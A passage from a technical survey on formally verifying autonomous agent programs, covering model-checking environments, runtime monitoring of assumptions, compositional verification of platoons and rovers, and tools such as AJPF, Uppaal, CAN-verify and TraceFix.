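Even the largest of these checks allowed only one in every 131,072 possible combinations. Dennis and colleagues state the permitted inputs alongside each result.

Some of the omissions are probably harmless. To decide whether a fault is repairable, the agent checks only whether the thruster is on its first fuel line, so reports about the second line may make no difference. The plans for reaching a position treat the position as a variable, so a result for `middle` probably holds for `left` too, although nobody proved this. Other omissions clearly matter. A satellite whose y thruster can break may never reach its position, even if the x thruster is always repairable.

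Many of the 34 million combinations make no physical sense, such as being close to eight positions at once. Suppose the satellite can be close to at most one position and have a route to at most one, and each thruster uses exactly one fuel line. That leaves 9 × 9 × 2³ × 2³ = 5,184 combinations, which still include every thruster fault. This is about 20 times as many as in the largest check, but about 6,500 times fewer than the full number. The reduction assumes that the sensor hardware never gives contradictory readings.

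### Allowing too much and allowing too little

An environment that supplies every combination of percepts in every order is an over-approximation, meaning it allows everything the real world could do to the agent and possibly more. If a requirement holds on every run in this environment, it also holds on every real run, because the real runs are among those checked.

The drawback is false alarms. The checker may report an error that occurs only when the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time, and somebody then has to decide whether that can happen. Dennis and colleagues call it debatable whether this combination is unrealistic, because sensors can fail.

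False alarms are particularly common for requirements containing "eventually". The random environment does not model the effects of actions, so it includes a run in which the satellite sets off but never arrives, and the agent never believes it is in position. The satellite properties therefore begin with conditions such as "if journeys succeed". The cruise-control requirement is an "always" property and needs no such condition.

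Restricting the inputs, by contrast, removes runs that could really happen, so the checker may miss a real error, and the result holds only for the inputs that remain. In an example from Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, an agent has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is one. The two percepts give four cases. If the programmer gave the plans the wrong priority, the agent follows the path into the obstacle, but only when it perceives both. A verifier who assumed that obstacles and paths never appear together would check only three cases and miss the error. Dennis reports that mistakes about several events happening at once are typical of those the method finds, so ruling out combinations may remove the cases in which errors occur.

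A single check can use both simplifications. In the satellite check with one faulty thruster, the environment lets the x thruster break and recover in any pattern, including patterns no real thruster would produce. It never lets the y or z thruster break, so the result does not cover those failures, which could happen on a real satellite.

Even with all 16 combinations, the cruise-control environment is restricted, because Dennis and colleagues limit the search by treating reasoning as instantaneous and changing the percepts only when the agent acts. In a real car, the gap could become unsafe while the agent runs several reasoning cycles before its next action. The search does not cover that case, so the environment is an over-approximation only if reasoning is fast enough for such changes not to matter.

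### Writing the assumptions down

A verifier can put an assumption in either the formula or the environment. An assumption in the formula is visible to anyone who reads the result, but it enlarges the property's automaton, which was the obstacle with the satellite's three thrusters. An assumption in the environment reduces the number of states, but it is hidden in Java code unless somebody documents it.

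Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, keep the advantage of smaller environments while making the assumptions explicit. They write the assumptions as a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. Software then generates from it both the Java environment for AJPF and a monitor that checks during operation whether the real environment meets the same assumptions.

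Trace expressions proved hard for non-specialists to write. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a simpler language with three kinds of rule. A "when" rule restricts which beliefs can hold together, as in `when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe`. A "before" rule sets an order, and a "cause" rule requires an action to produce a certain belief.

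They tested the approach on a cruise-control agent and on an agent with 15 plans that patrols four points with a simulated Mars rover:

| Agent | Assumptions | States without them | States with them | Time without them | Time with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 2018 | The driver never presses both pedals, and accelerates only when it is safe | 4,906 | 1,677 | 32 min 17 s | 8 min 22 s |
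| Cruise control, 2021 | The driver accelerates only when it is safe, and has accelerated before the car reaches the speed limit | 7,378 | 2,947 | 12 min 7 s | 4 min 33 s |
| Mars rover, 2021 | Nine rules about the wheels, mast and arm | Ran out of memory | 10,438 | – | 51 s |

The cruise-control property is that once the agent has believed `safe`, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. The two papers use different assumptions and report different baselines for this property, so their figures are not directly comparable. In each paper, the assumptions cut the number of states to between a third and two fifths of the baseline.

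The rover gained more from the assumptions, because its check did not finish without them. It has eight on-off percepts, which give 256 combinations. Two of the rules exclude combinations in which the mast or the arm is both open and closed, which leaves 144. Three others require the wheels, mast and arm to be ready before any movement is complete. Under the remaining four, commands to open or close the mast and arm always succeed. This assumes that the hardware never fails, which is much less certain than that a mast cannot be open and closed at once.

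Assumptions that look harmless can also be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues justify the 2021 speed-limit rule by saying that a car must have accelerated to reach the limit. But the rule refers to the driver accelerating, and the agent's main task is to accelerate when the driver does nothing. If the agent reaches the speed limit without the driver ever touching the pedal, the car is working as intended but is outside the verified environment. Ferrando and colleagues could have expressed the intended rule in the same language by referring to the agent's action `accelerate`.

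Errors can also arise when software turns the assumptions into an environment. The 2018 paper's formula for the permitted combinations requires exactly one percept from each excluded pair, so the driver would always be pressing one of the two pedals. This may be a misprint, and the 2021 paper's formula matches the rules as stated. In both papers, Ferrando and colleagues leave for future work the proof that the generated environments express their trace expressions correctly.

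### Checking the assumptions at run time

The monitor receives an event whenever the abstraction engine adds or removes a fact, and whenever the agent acts. For the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, it distinguishes three situations: neither `safe` nor `driver_accelerates` holds, only `safe` holds, or both hold. It reports a violation if `driver_accelerates` becomes true when neither holds, or if `safe` becomes false when both hold. A driver can therefore violate the assumption without doing anything new, for instance by keeping a foot on the accelerator when the car in front brakes.

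To test the monitor, Ferrando and colleagues changed the cruise-control agent so that it no longer overrides the driver. If the driver keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation, the car can never brake, so the property is false in the unrestricted environment. AJPF still verified the agent in the restricted environment, where the driver never accelerates unsafely. In a motorway simulation, unsafe acceleration could cause a crash, and the monitor logged a violation as soon as the acceleration began.

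In the rover simulation, the mast was deliberately prevented from opening. The monitor did not react immediately because the failure produced no event for it to check. It reported a violation at the next event, a command to the wheels, because the rule allowed only the belief that the mast was open at that point. If a rule has no time limit, the monitor cannot detect a missing event until another event occurs instead.

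Ferrando and colleagues measured an average monitoring time of about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the cruise control and 0.68 for the rover. The time did not grow over runs of up to about 500 events, and memory use hardly changed. They used a computer with a 2.8 gigahertz processor and 16 gigabytes of memory, so a real rover's processor would probably take longer. Monitoring needs little computation because the monitor follows only the run that actually happens, whereas the model checker has to explore every possible run.

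The monitor receives the same discrete facts as the agent, not the measurements behind them. It can detect when facts arrive in a combination or order that the verification excluded, but it cannot check whether they are true. A false report of `safe` is a permitted event, so the monitor raises no alarm.

### After a violation

A violated assumption means the verification no longer covers what the system is doing. During testing, developers can correct the assumption, generate a new environment and verify the agent again. For systems already in use, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human or a fail-safe system, or reasoning about whether the current situation is safe. Their experiments included none of these responses, and Dennis lists similar options without discussing which to choose. A fail-safe system would have to work when the assumptions are false, so its verification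 could not rely on them.

Not every violation is dangerous. A driver who presses both pedals may violate an assumption without any risk of a crash. An agent that shut down at every violation would be of little use. Ferrando and colleagues leave to further research how to tell serious violations from harmless ones.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) offers a partial solution for systems that contain a neural network. The method computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system satisfies the property, so nobody has to guess what the network will output. A monitor then checks the network's actual outputs against this assumption. Because the assumption excludes only output sequences that do not guarantee safety, unexpected but harmless outputs should cause fewer violations than they would under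 assumptions chosen to reduce the number of states. However, the computation requires a complete finite model of the rest of the system, so it is still subject to state-space explosion.

Certifiers face a related problem, because evidence from before deployment and from operation often ends up in separate arguments. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) criticise this separation in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* because such arguments cannot adapt when the system or its conditions change. For a monitored agent, both kinds of evidence should be in the same argument, because the model-checking result applies only while the monitor's assumptions hold.

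## Verifying agents one at a time and combining the results

Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so a verifier can replace them with assumptions too. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the verifier proves that each component meets its guarantee if its assumptions about the others hold, and then shows that the other components' guarantees satisfy those assumptions. The verifier doesn't have to search the combined state space, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

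### Two rescue robots

Dennis and colleagues extend their search robot example with a second robot. The searcher looks for a buried human and sends the position to the lifter, which removes the rubble. The aim is to show that if the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter eventually believes that the human is free. The argument has four steps:

| Step | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
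| 1 | Whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, it eventually believes it has told the lifter | AJPF, on the searcher alone |
| 2 | Whenever the searcher believes it has told the lifter, the lifter eventually believes it has received the message | Assumed |
| 3 | Whenever the lifter believes it has received the message, it eventually believes the human is free | AJPF, on the lifter alone |
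| 4 | Whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter eventually believes the human is free | Deduced from 1, 2 and 3 |

In the two AJPF checks, random percepts and messages replace everything outside the agent. The deduction starts from any moment when the searcher believes it has found a human. Step 1 implies that the searcher will later believe it has sent the message, step 2 that the lifter will later believe the message has arrived, and step 3 that the lifter will later believe the human is free. Dennis and colleagues carried out this deduction with the Logics Workbench, without running the two robots together.

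If the radio fails, step 2 is false and the conclusion no longer follows, even though both robots behave exactly as verified. The conclusion is also about beliefs, which may be wrong. In the printed formulas, which Dennis and colleagues simplified for presentation, the searcher is guaranteed to report some square, but not necessarily the right one. The lifter believes that the human is free because it has moved some rubble, so it could form this belief in the wrong place.

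A more careful and realistic lifter keeps working until its sensors report that the area is clear. Step 3 then fails, because the sensors may never report this. AJPF could verify only that once the lifter believes a human is at some position, it eventually either intends to free the human or believes the human is free. To recover the original conclusion from this weaker guarantee, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that whenever the lifter intends to free the human, it eventually believes the rubble is clear.

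### Adding two searches instead of multiplying them

The satellite checks show how much this approach could reduce the number of states to search. The check that the formation leader eventually believes the line is complete covered 1,381 states, and the check that a follower reports its arrival covered 472. Together they covered 1,853 states in less than 22 minutes. A joint search of the leader and one follower could cover up to 1,381 × 472 = 651,832 states, and a search with all four followers could cover up to about 69 trillion.

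The real numbers would probably be much lower, because the agents' messages rule out most combinations. For example, a follower cannot report its arrival before the leader has given it a position. The separate searches are also larger than necessary, since random messages include sequences that no real partner would send. The actual saving is therefore unknown. But adding another kind of agent requires only one more search when agents are verified separately, whereas it multiplies the number of combinations in a joint search.

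The leader's check assumes that every satellite responds. The follower's result establishes most of this assumption if messages arrive in both directions, the follower gets a route and its journey succeeds. That result covers only a follower assigned to the middle position, with no thruster faults.

### A vehicle platoon

Kamali and colleagues used a similar method on a platoon, a line of road vehicles in which a professional driver steers the first and the others follow automatically. To join, a vehicle asks the leader for a place. The leader tells the vehicle behind that place to drop back and, once there is room, sends its agreement to the joining vehicle, whose driver then changes lane by hand. The joining vehicle's agent switches on automatic speed control, closes the gap to the vehicle ahead, switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader. The leader then tells the vehicle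 behind to close its gap.

A Gwendolen agent with 28 beliefs, 14 actions or messages, and 12 goals makes these decisions in each following vehicle. The team ran the same code in a driving simulator and on small outdoor robot vehicles. Using AJPF, they verified, for instance, that a vehicle never starts to change lane if it never believes it has the leader's agreement, and never switches to automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front.

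The checks were infeasible with random percepts and messages. Kamali and colleagues therefore wrote two small models, one of the communication and one of the vehicle, which supply only inputs that could plausibly occur. With these models, verifying the agent took around 20 minutes, but the result does not cover completely unexpected inputs. The time is also uncertain, because Kamali and colleagues gave around 12 hours in a 2016 preprint and still mention 12 hours for some properties in the conclusion of the 2017 article.

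AJPF could not check a whole platoon, and it has no clock. For questions about timing and coordination, the team used Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, which are finite machines with clocks whose transitions can depend on how much time has passed. Uppaal does not need to know why an agent acts, so Kamali and colleagues reduced each agent to its inputs and outputs:

1. AJPF generated the agent's state graph, with 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions.
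2. An algorithm deleted all internal beliefs and intentions. This left 650 states empty, and the algorithm removed them.
3. It merged states with the same contents and the same outgoing transitions, which left 174 states.
4. Two further kinds of merging, repeated until nothing changed, left 34 states.
5. The team built a Uppaal automaton with 29 locations from this graph by hand.

The last step was manual because the graph had no timing and because a single AJPF state can contain both a new belief and an action, which must be separate steps in Uppaal.

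### The theorem that combines the two checks

For two vehicles, the whole system is V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂. Here V is a vehicle's control system and surroundings, A is its agent, C is the communication between the vehicles, and ∥ means "running together with". A prime marks a simplified version: V′ and C′ have no timing, and A′ has no beliefs or intentions. Let φₐ be a requirement about the agents' beliefs and decisions, and φₜ a requirement about timing. The theorem has three premises:

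- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ satisfies φₐ.
- V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ satisfies φₐ.
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ satisfies φₜ.

If all three hold, the whole system satisfies both φₐ and φₜ. AJPF establishes the first two premises, and Uppaal the third.

Kamali and colleagues sketch a proof. Removing time limits only adds possible behaviour, so V′ and C′ are over-approximations, and what AJPF proves with them also holds with the timed versions. Each part of φₐ concerns a single agent, so it remains true when the other vehicle joins the system. The reduced agents have the same timing as the full ones, so Uppaal's result also holds for the full agents.

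The argument works only if the agents' reasoning takes negligible time. Each requirement must also keep timing and belief separate. "The manoeuvre finishes within 5 seconds, and the agent believes it has started" is allowed, because one tool can check the timing and the other can check the belief. "Within 5 seconds, the agent believes the manoeuvre has started" is not allowed, because it puts a time limit on the belief itself. This excludes any requirement that an agent notice something in time.

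Uppaal checked a leader with three followers in under 3 seconds. It verified that a vehicle receives the leader's agreement only after its neighbour has made room, that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds, and that leaving takes 30 to 50 seconds. In the model, a lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds, and making room or closing a gap takes 5 to 15 seconds each. These times alone would allow a vehicle to join in 30 seconds, so the model presumably adds delays for communication. Kamali and colleagues attribute the short checking time to the leader handling one request at a time, which leaves few events that can happen in different orders.

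The whole analysis assumes reliable communication. Kamali and colleagues justify this by saying that a platoon with unreliable communication would dissolve. However, the verified agent has no procedure for dissolving the platoon or for keeping it safe while messages are late. Adding these two procedures enlarged the state space so much that AJPF could not verify any property. Composition had removed the number of vehicles as an obstacle, but a single agent could still be too large to verify.

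### Changing one component

Separate checks can also save work when part of a system changes. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds a controller that decides whether there is room to change lane. In the model, each vehicle has a reservation, the stretch of road it occupies plus its braking distance. Before changing lane, a vehicle sets a claim on the space it wants, much like using a turn signal. It may turn the claim into a reservation only if the claim overlaps no other vehicle's claim or reservation.

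They did not run AJPF again, because the new controller exchanges the same sequences of signals with the agent as before. They used Uppaal to check a leader and four vehicles, and showed that the system cannot get stuck, that vehicles can still join and leave, and that the time limits still hold. To show that reservations never overlap, they reused a general proof from the theorem prover Isabelle, after showing that their controller is a special case of the one in that proof.

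The paper's introduction describes the agent's code as unchanged, but a later passage mentions "only minor changes". If the code did change, the AJPF result strictly applies only to the old version.

In each check, Kamali and colleagues keep simplified versions of the other components in the model instead of replacing them with guarantees, so they don't have to work out what each component guarantees. However, they acknowledge that large parts of the state space remain.

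### Several tools on one rover

In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) used a different tool for each part of a simulated Mars rover. With AJPF, they verified that whenever the Gwendolen agent sets off for a waypoint, it eventually believes it has arrived. They used Dafny to prove that a model of the agent's decisions selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready. With FDR4, a model checker for message-passing processes, they verified that a command to the arm eventually receives a result. During the simulation, monitors checked that wind and radiation readings met the Dafny model's assumptions.

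No theorem connects these results. Cardoso and colleagues leave linking them to future work, so the evidence covers four parts of the rover but is not a proof about the whole rover.

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, last revised in August 2026, provide rules for making the connection. Each component has a contract: if its input satisfies the assumption A, its output eventually satisfies the guarantee G. For two components in a row, the rule is:

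Suppose that if assumption A₁ holds, component 1 eventually achieves G₁ (A₁ → ◇G₁), and that if assumption A₂ holds, component 2 eventually achieves G₂ (A₂ → ◇G₂). If the output of component 1 is the input of component 2, and G₁ implies A₂, then A₁ is enough to ensure that G₂ eventually holds (A₁ → ◇G₂).

Other rules cover a component that sends output to several others and a component that needs input from several. The rule for several inputs assumes that an output stays available once it is produced. Otherwise, a radiation warning could lapse before the position report arrived, and the agent might never have both. Whoever applies the rule must make sure this can't happen. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso et al., 2020) presents an earlier version of the rules and combines a route planner verified in Event-B, a proof-based method, with a Gwendolen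 agent.

Luckcuck and colleagues' example is a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store and turns back if it detects dangerous radiation. They derived by hand that if the rover has exactly one estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative, the agent's guarantee eventually holds. The evidence that each component meets its contract varies a great deal:

| Component | Guarantee | Evidence |
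|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Gives exactly one estimated position | Reading the code |
| Navigation | Reports arrival exactly when the estimated position is the one it was sent to | 47 simulated journeys |
| Agent | Inspects each waypoint and moves on, or returns to the entrance if radiation is dangerous | AJPF |
| Radiation sensor | Reports green below 120, orange from 120 and red from 250 | Proof by hand |

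The combined result is only as reliable as the weakest of these. The simulated journeys ended 21.4 centimetres from the target on average, within the 25-centimetre tolerance that Luckcuck and colleagues had set, so they conclude that navigation meets its contract. But the worst journey ended 43 centimetres away. They also report a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, which cannot be right, since the worst journey alone would put it above 3 centimetres.

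Contracts make components replaceable. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote a second version of the agent in Dafny and proved that it meets the same contract, so they did not have to change the derivation for the whole rover.

They also reviewed 56 published verifications of autonomous systems to see where their approach would apply. It suited 20 of them. Another 20 involved swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar components, which the rules do not cover.

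### Any number of identical agents

Kamali and colleagues write that they can verify platoons of arbitrary length by adding vehicles to the Uppaal model, but each length needs its own check, because proving a property for a platoon with three followers does not prove it for one with six. Parameterised verification instead treats the number of agents as an unknown n and proves the property for every n at once.

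One method is to count agents instead of tracking each one. Suppose the leader of a vehicle platoon, when idle, permits one follower to change lane and is then busy until that follower reports that it has finished. The requirement is that two followers never change lane at the same time. The checker records only whether the leader is idle or busy, and whether the number of followers changing lane is zero, one, or more than one. That gives six combinations. Starting from "idle, zero", the system can only go to "busy, one", and from there it can only return to "idle, zero". The other four combinations never occur, so the requirement holds for any number of followers.

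Like symmetry reduction, this works only if the vehicles are interchangeable. For some simple designs, such as a ring of agents that pass a single token around, theorists have proved that checking every system up to a certain small size is enough to verify all larger ones.

A third method is induction. The distance rule behind the cruise-control agent's `safe` percept has a proof of this general kind. According to Dennis and colleagues, Loos and colleagues started with two cars in one lane and worked up to any number of cars and lanes. If no car can hit the one directly in front, a longer line adds more pairs of neighbours but no new kind of collision. That proof concerns the control rule, not a BDI program.

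Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can solve the general problem for every system, even if each system of a given size has finitely many states. Parameterised verification also offers little when agents do different jobs, like the searcher and the lifter, or when one agent's memory grows with the group, as it does for the formation leader, which stores a position for each satellite by name.

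The unknown can also be the size of the environment rather than the number of agents. Luckcuck and colleagues report that some of them, in earlier work, could not model check a rover's route planner on grids larger than 4 by 4. They then used Event-B to prove the requirements for grids of any size, but had to replace the planner with a simplified model.

### Where composition fails

In the first version of the platoon study, the model of the vehicle reported a successful lane change every time the agent requested one. The agent had no plans for a failed lane change, and verification did not reveal this because no lane change failed in the model. The team found the mistake in simulation and corrected both the model and the agent. The combining theorem does not protect against such mistakes, because it guarantees only that V′ allows everything V does, not that V allows everything a real vehicle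 does.

The 2018 proof about lane changes assumes that every vehicle, including those outside the platoon, keeps its distance and that none moves into space that a platoon vehicle has claimed or reserved. A driver who cuts in without looking violates these assumptions, and checking the platoon's own software cannot prevent that.

Circular assumptions can make a combined conclusion false even when every separate result is true. Suppose vehicle A changes lane once vehicle B has made room, and B makes room once A has changed lane. Each vehicle eventually acts if the other does, yet both may wait forever. Circular reasoning can be sound, however, for requirements that something never happens. If both vehicles follow the rules at the start, and each follows them at the next step if both have followed them so far, then neither ever breaks them.

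Luckcuck and colleagues exclude circular contracts. Their inspection rover meets this condition even though the agent sends commands to navigation and navigation reports back. Navigation assumes only that there is exactly one estimated position, which comes from localisation, so the assumptions do not form a circle.

Some requirements depend on several components. Luckcuck and colleagues applied their rules to another rover, which must never run out of battery. Meeting this requirement depends on the battery monitor, the choice of destination and the length of the route. From the components' contracts they could derive only that the rover recharges fully when it needs to, which does not rule out running flat on the way to the charger. Earlier work on this rover had proved the full requirement by starting from it and using a model checker to show that the components' contracts imply it. So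 composition can handle such requirements, but somebody has to state them first and choose contracts that are strong enough.

People can also introduce errors when they translate between tools. The inspection rover's contract requires the agent to inspect each waypoint it reaches. Luckcuck and colleagues first translated this for AJPF as "after arriving at waypoint 4, the agent eventually performs `inspect`". But the action `inspect` does not name a waypoint, so an agent that reached waypoint 4 without inspecting it and later inspected waypoint 5 would pass. They noticed this and added a check that the agent comes to believe it has inspected the waypoint. AJPF could not have detected the problem, because the formula it received was true.

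## What other verification tools have reached

The platoon agent with plans for late messages was too large for AJPF even when checked on its own. Another tool might have been able to verify it, since AJPF spends much of its time simulating Java instructions. Like AJPF, several alternatives explore states one by one, while others process whole sets of states at once or use mathematical proof. Some have handled far larger state spaces than AJPF, but the largest of those state spaces include very little of the agents' reasoning.

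### Checkers built on the agent language's interpreter

AJPF runs an agent's interpreter inside JPF. *Model checking agent programs by using the program interpreter* (Jongmans, Hindriks and Van Riemsdijk, 2010) describes a checker for the BDI language GOAL that doesn't need JPF. The checker uses the GOAL interpreter directly to compute the next states and otherwise searches much as AJPF does.

A checker that uses the same interpreter as the deployed program was significantly faster than both AJPF and a checker based on Maude, a language that describes systems by rewriting rules. It did not yet have slicing or any other state-space reduction. Because the interpreter is the same, little is lost compared with checking the deployed program itself. However, the test case was a single agent stacking blocks, with no random outcomes. The comparison shows that the JPF layer in AJPF slows checking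 considerably, but not how large an agent the new checker could handle.

*Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) applies a similar idea to several agents. A translator runs vGOAL's decision process in every reachable state, writes out the resulting state graph, and passes it to an existing model checker, either NuSMV, which gives yes-or-no answers, or Storm, which calculates probabilities.

In the case study, three warehouse robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off station, and a fourth agent allocates locations so that the robots do not collide. Every action can succeed or fail. The first property is that battery levels and locations are always safe. The second is that at least one run completes all deliveries without an error. This is a weak requirement because it holds even if nearly all the other runs fail.

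| Deliveries per robot | States | Generating the model | Checking with NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all from the same station | 1,799 | 1 min 30 s | 2 s |
| 2, all from the same station | 8,484 | 17 min 47 s | 28 s |
| 2, each robot using both stations | 22,572 | 1 h 45 min | 3 min 45 s |
| 3, each robot using one station | 22,652 | 1 h 47 min | 3 min 40 s |
| 3, each robot using both stations | 45,743 | 6 h 57 min | 24 min 21 s |

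From the first row to the last, the number of states increases 25-fold and the generation time 277-fold. The translator generates 20 states per second in the smallest case and fewer than 2 in the largest. AJPF processed about 50 per second on the 35-plan satellite program. The programs and computers differ, and a state with three robots may take more work to process, but these figures are not evidence that the vGOAL translator is generally faster than AJPF.

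To find errors sooner, the same paper proposes checking each robot alone with its full list of deliveries, then all three robots together with one delivery each, in all eight combinations of stations. For the largest case, these 11 checks took 25 minutes in total instead of more than 7 hours. Any error they find is real, but they can miss errors. For example, two robots might block each other only when one is on its second delivery and the other is still on its first.

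### When the model and the interpreter disagree

*Model Checking of vGOAL* includes a proof that the generated model behaves exactly as vGOAL's formal semantics prescribes. A year later, Yang and Holvoet pointed out in *Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making* that the interpreter controlling the robots followed a different rule from the checker, so the proof was not enough to show that the robots would behave as the model did.

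In their example, two robots each drive to an intermediate point and then request the same final location. The first to request it gets it, and robot 1 has priority if they make their requests together. The interpreter makes a new decision as soon as one robot arrives, so robot 2 can get the location by arriving first. The checker's model waits until both have arrived, so robot 1 always gets it. The checker would therefore miss any error that occurs only when robot 2 goes first.

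Yang and Holvoet changed the interpreter to match the model, because changing the model instead would have made the state space exponentially larger. All robots now wait until the slowest has finished its action. A programmer can shorten the wait by splitting a long journey into several moves. Yang and Holvoet expect this to increase the number of states only linearly, but they leave the experiments for future work.

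### CAN agents as graphs

*CAN-verify* (Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, 2023) checks programs in the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), a BDI language in which an agent can pursue tasks concurrently and recover from failed plans. The tool represents an agent as a bigraph, a mathematical structure that records how things are nested and linked, and translates CAN's execution rules into rules for rewriting this graph. It applies these rules in every possible way to generate the states, then uses PRISM to check the properties.

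The tool can find subtle errors in very short programs. It found one in a three-plan program for a drone that collects dust samples and takes photographs at the same time. The dust task takes the working memory and later needs the storage, while the photo task takes them in the reverse order. If each takes its first resource before the other finishes, neither can continue. The tool showed that the mission did not always succeed. After the programmer made the drone do one task after the other, the mission succeeded in every run.

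The scalability test used a robot that cleans and inspects every floor of a building. The time to construct the model grew exponentially with the number of floors, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours at 20 floors. The printed program for two floors has seven plans. If each further floor needs three more, as the pattern suggests, the program for 20 floors would have 61, more than any program checked with AJPF. But this robot receives no percepts from a changing environment, and only its own actions change its beliefs, so the branching that dominated the satellite checks is absent.

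Xu and colleagues do not consider the long times a problem in practice, because CAN-verify is meant for use during design. The tool records the effects of actions but cannot make a real robot perform them, so a deployed agent would need another implementation, and somebody would have to show that it behaves like the CAN program. However, CAN-verify considers every applicable plan, so its results do not depend on the order in which the programmer listed them, whereas Gwendolen always picks the first applicable plan.

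### Handling sets of states

The tools described so far generate states individually. A symbolic model checker works with sets of states, which it represents as formulas. MCMAS, a symbolic checker for multi-agent systems, stores these formulas as binary decision diagrams. A diagram determines whether a state belongs to a set by testing one on-off variable after another, and it stores repeated parts only once. For example, the set of all states in which `safe` is true needs a single test, whether the system has four variables or a hundred.

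The checker starts with a diagram for the initial states, computes a diagram for everything reachable in one more step, adds it to the first, and repeats until nothing new appears. The time and memory it needs depend on the size of the diagrams rather than the number of states. Sixteen extra percepts about the weather and the radio would add nothing to the cruise-control agent's diagrams if they could vary freely. Symbolic checkers have handled models of multi-agent systems with 10³⁰ or more states.

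The diagrams can also grow exponentially. Suppose two robots each store a 20-digit binary code, and the checker must represent the set of states in which the codes are equal. The diagram has 62 nodes if it alternates between the robots' digits, but more than 3 million if it tests all of the first robot's digits before the second's, because it then needs a separate node for each possible first code. A good order keeps this diagram small, but for some functions, such as the middle binary digit of a product, every order gives an exponentially large diagram.

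For BDI programs, the main obstacle is translating the program into such a tool's input language. MCMAS uses ISPL, in which the user lists each agent's possible states, the actions available in each state, and their effects. In *Using Java Pathfinder to Reason about Agent Systems*, Raimondi (2015), who co-developed MCMAS, reports that developers very commonly object that they cannot translate their code to ISPL. He had met similar difficulties with other checkers. An automatic translation of a BDI program would have to express the interpreter, the plan library and the stacks of intentions as formulas with a fixed number of variables.

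The vGOAL translator doesn't avoid this obstacle, because it generates the states one by one before passing the list to NuSMV. NuSMV is also a symbolic checker, but most of the time is spent before its symbolic method can help.

Raimondi's solution was to let JPF generate the states from an existing simulation and pass them to other checkers. The example was a model of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the pilot misjudged the aircraft's speed and stalled it. Aviation safety experts helped write the model in Brahms, a language for simulating how people and automated systems work together. The aim was to show that the pilot could always have corrected the stall in time. JPF generated 28,648 states in 2.5 minutes, and Spin checked them in less than 2 seconds. This approach lets developers keep their own language, but the checker again has to work through an explicit list of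 states.

### A protocol with three agents, then four

Luckcuck and Cardoso (2021), in *Formal Verification of a Map Merging Protocol in the Multi-Agent Programming Contest*, checked only the map merging protocol of a large system. The agents, written in the BDI language Jason, had won the contest in 2019. Each agent starts with its own map, with its starting square at (0,0), and merges maps with team-mates when they meet.

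Every map has a leader. When an agent asks for a merge, its leader identifies the other map's leader and continues only if its own number is lower. It then asks the other leader for confirmation. The other leader refuses if it has lost control of its map to another merge in the meantime.

Luckcuck and Cardoso modelled this protocol in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for systems that exchange messages. One person translated the Jason code and its English description by hand, working part-time for about a year. The CSP model has about 440 lines, including comments. With three agents, the model has 1,597,190 states, and FDR, a model checker for CSP, finished the longest check in 8.88 seconds.

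With a fourth agent, the checks of individual scenarios, which had taken about 1 second each, took 97 seconds longer on average. The exhaustive checks used up all 8 gigabytes of the computer's memory, even though FDR processes states much faster than AJPF. In the auctions, adding a bidder had multiplied the checking time by seven to ten.

The CSP model leaves out the maps, the agents' movements, and how they assemble blocks. A mistake in the hand translation could also hide an error, so Luckcuck and Cardoso confirmed that the model could reproduce six scenarios from real matches. These checks show only that the model can behave like the program. Their main conclusion is that all maps eventually merge, but the check printed in the paper shows only that a complete merge is possible in the model.

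### Protocols for language-model agents

The largest recent searches concern agents whose decisions come from a language model, a neural network that generates text, rather than from a BDI program. Nobody can read these decisions from a plan library, but a group of such agents can still follow an explicit protocol for sharing files or exchanging messages.

In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model designs the protocol. From a description of the task, it lists the agents, the locks on shared resources, and the permitted messages, then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation for concurrent algorithms. Software translates the PlusCal code into the specification language TLA+, and the model checker TLC searches every order of steps and every choice. If TLC finds an error, the language model uses the counterexample to revise the steps.

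TLC checks that the agents never deadlock, that no two agents hold the same lock, and that finished agents leave no locks or unread messages behind. All 48 protocols in the study eventually passed, 30 of them at the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. They range in size from 30 states to 7.7 million. The largest protocol is for seven agents writing a long survey paper together, and its first version could deadlock because a coordinating agent might finish while another was still revising its part.

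TLC checked each final protocol in under 60 seconds, and usually in less than 1 second, but these times cover only the versions that passed. Five of the 29 repairs were needed because TLC had run out of time. In those cases, the language model lowered the limit on waiting messages, normally three per channel, or simplified how agents retry failed steps. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such simplifications can remove behaviour the task was meant to include.

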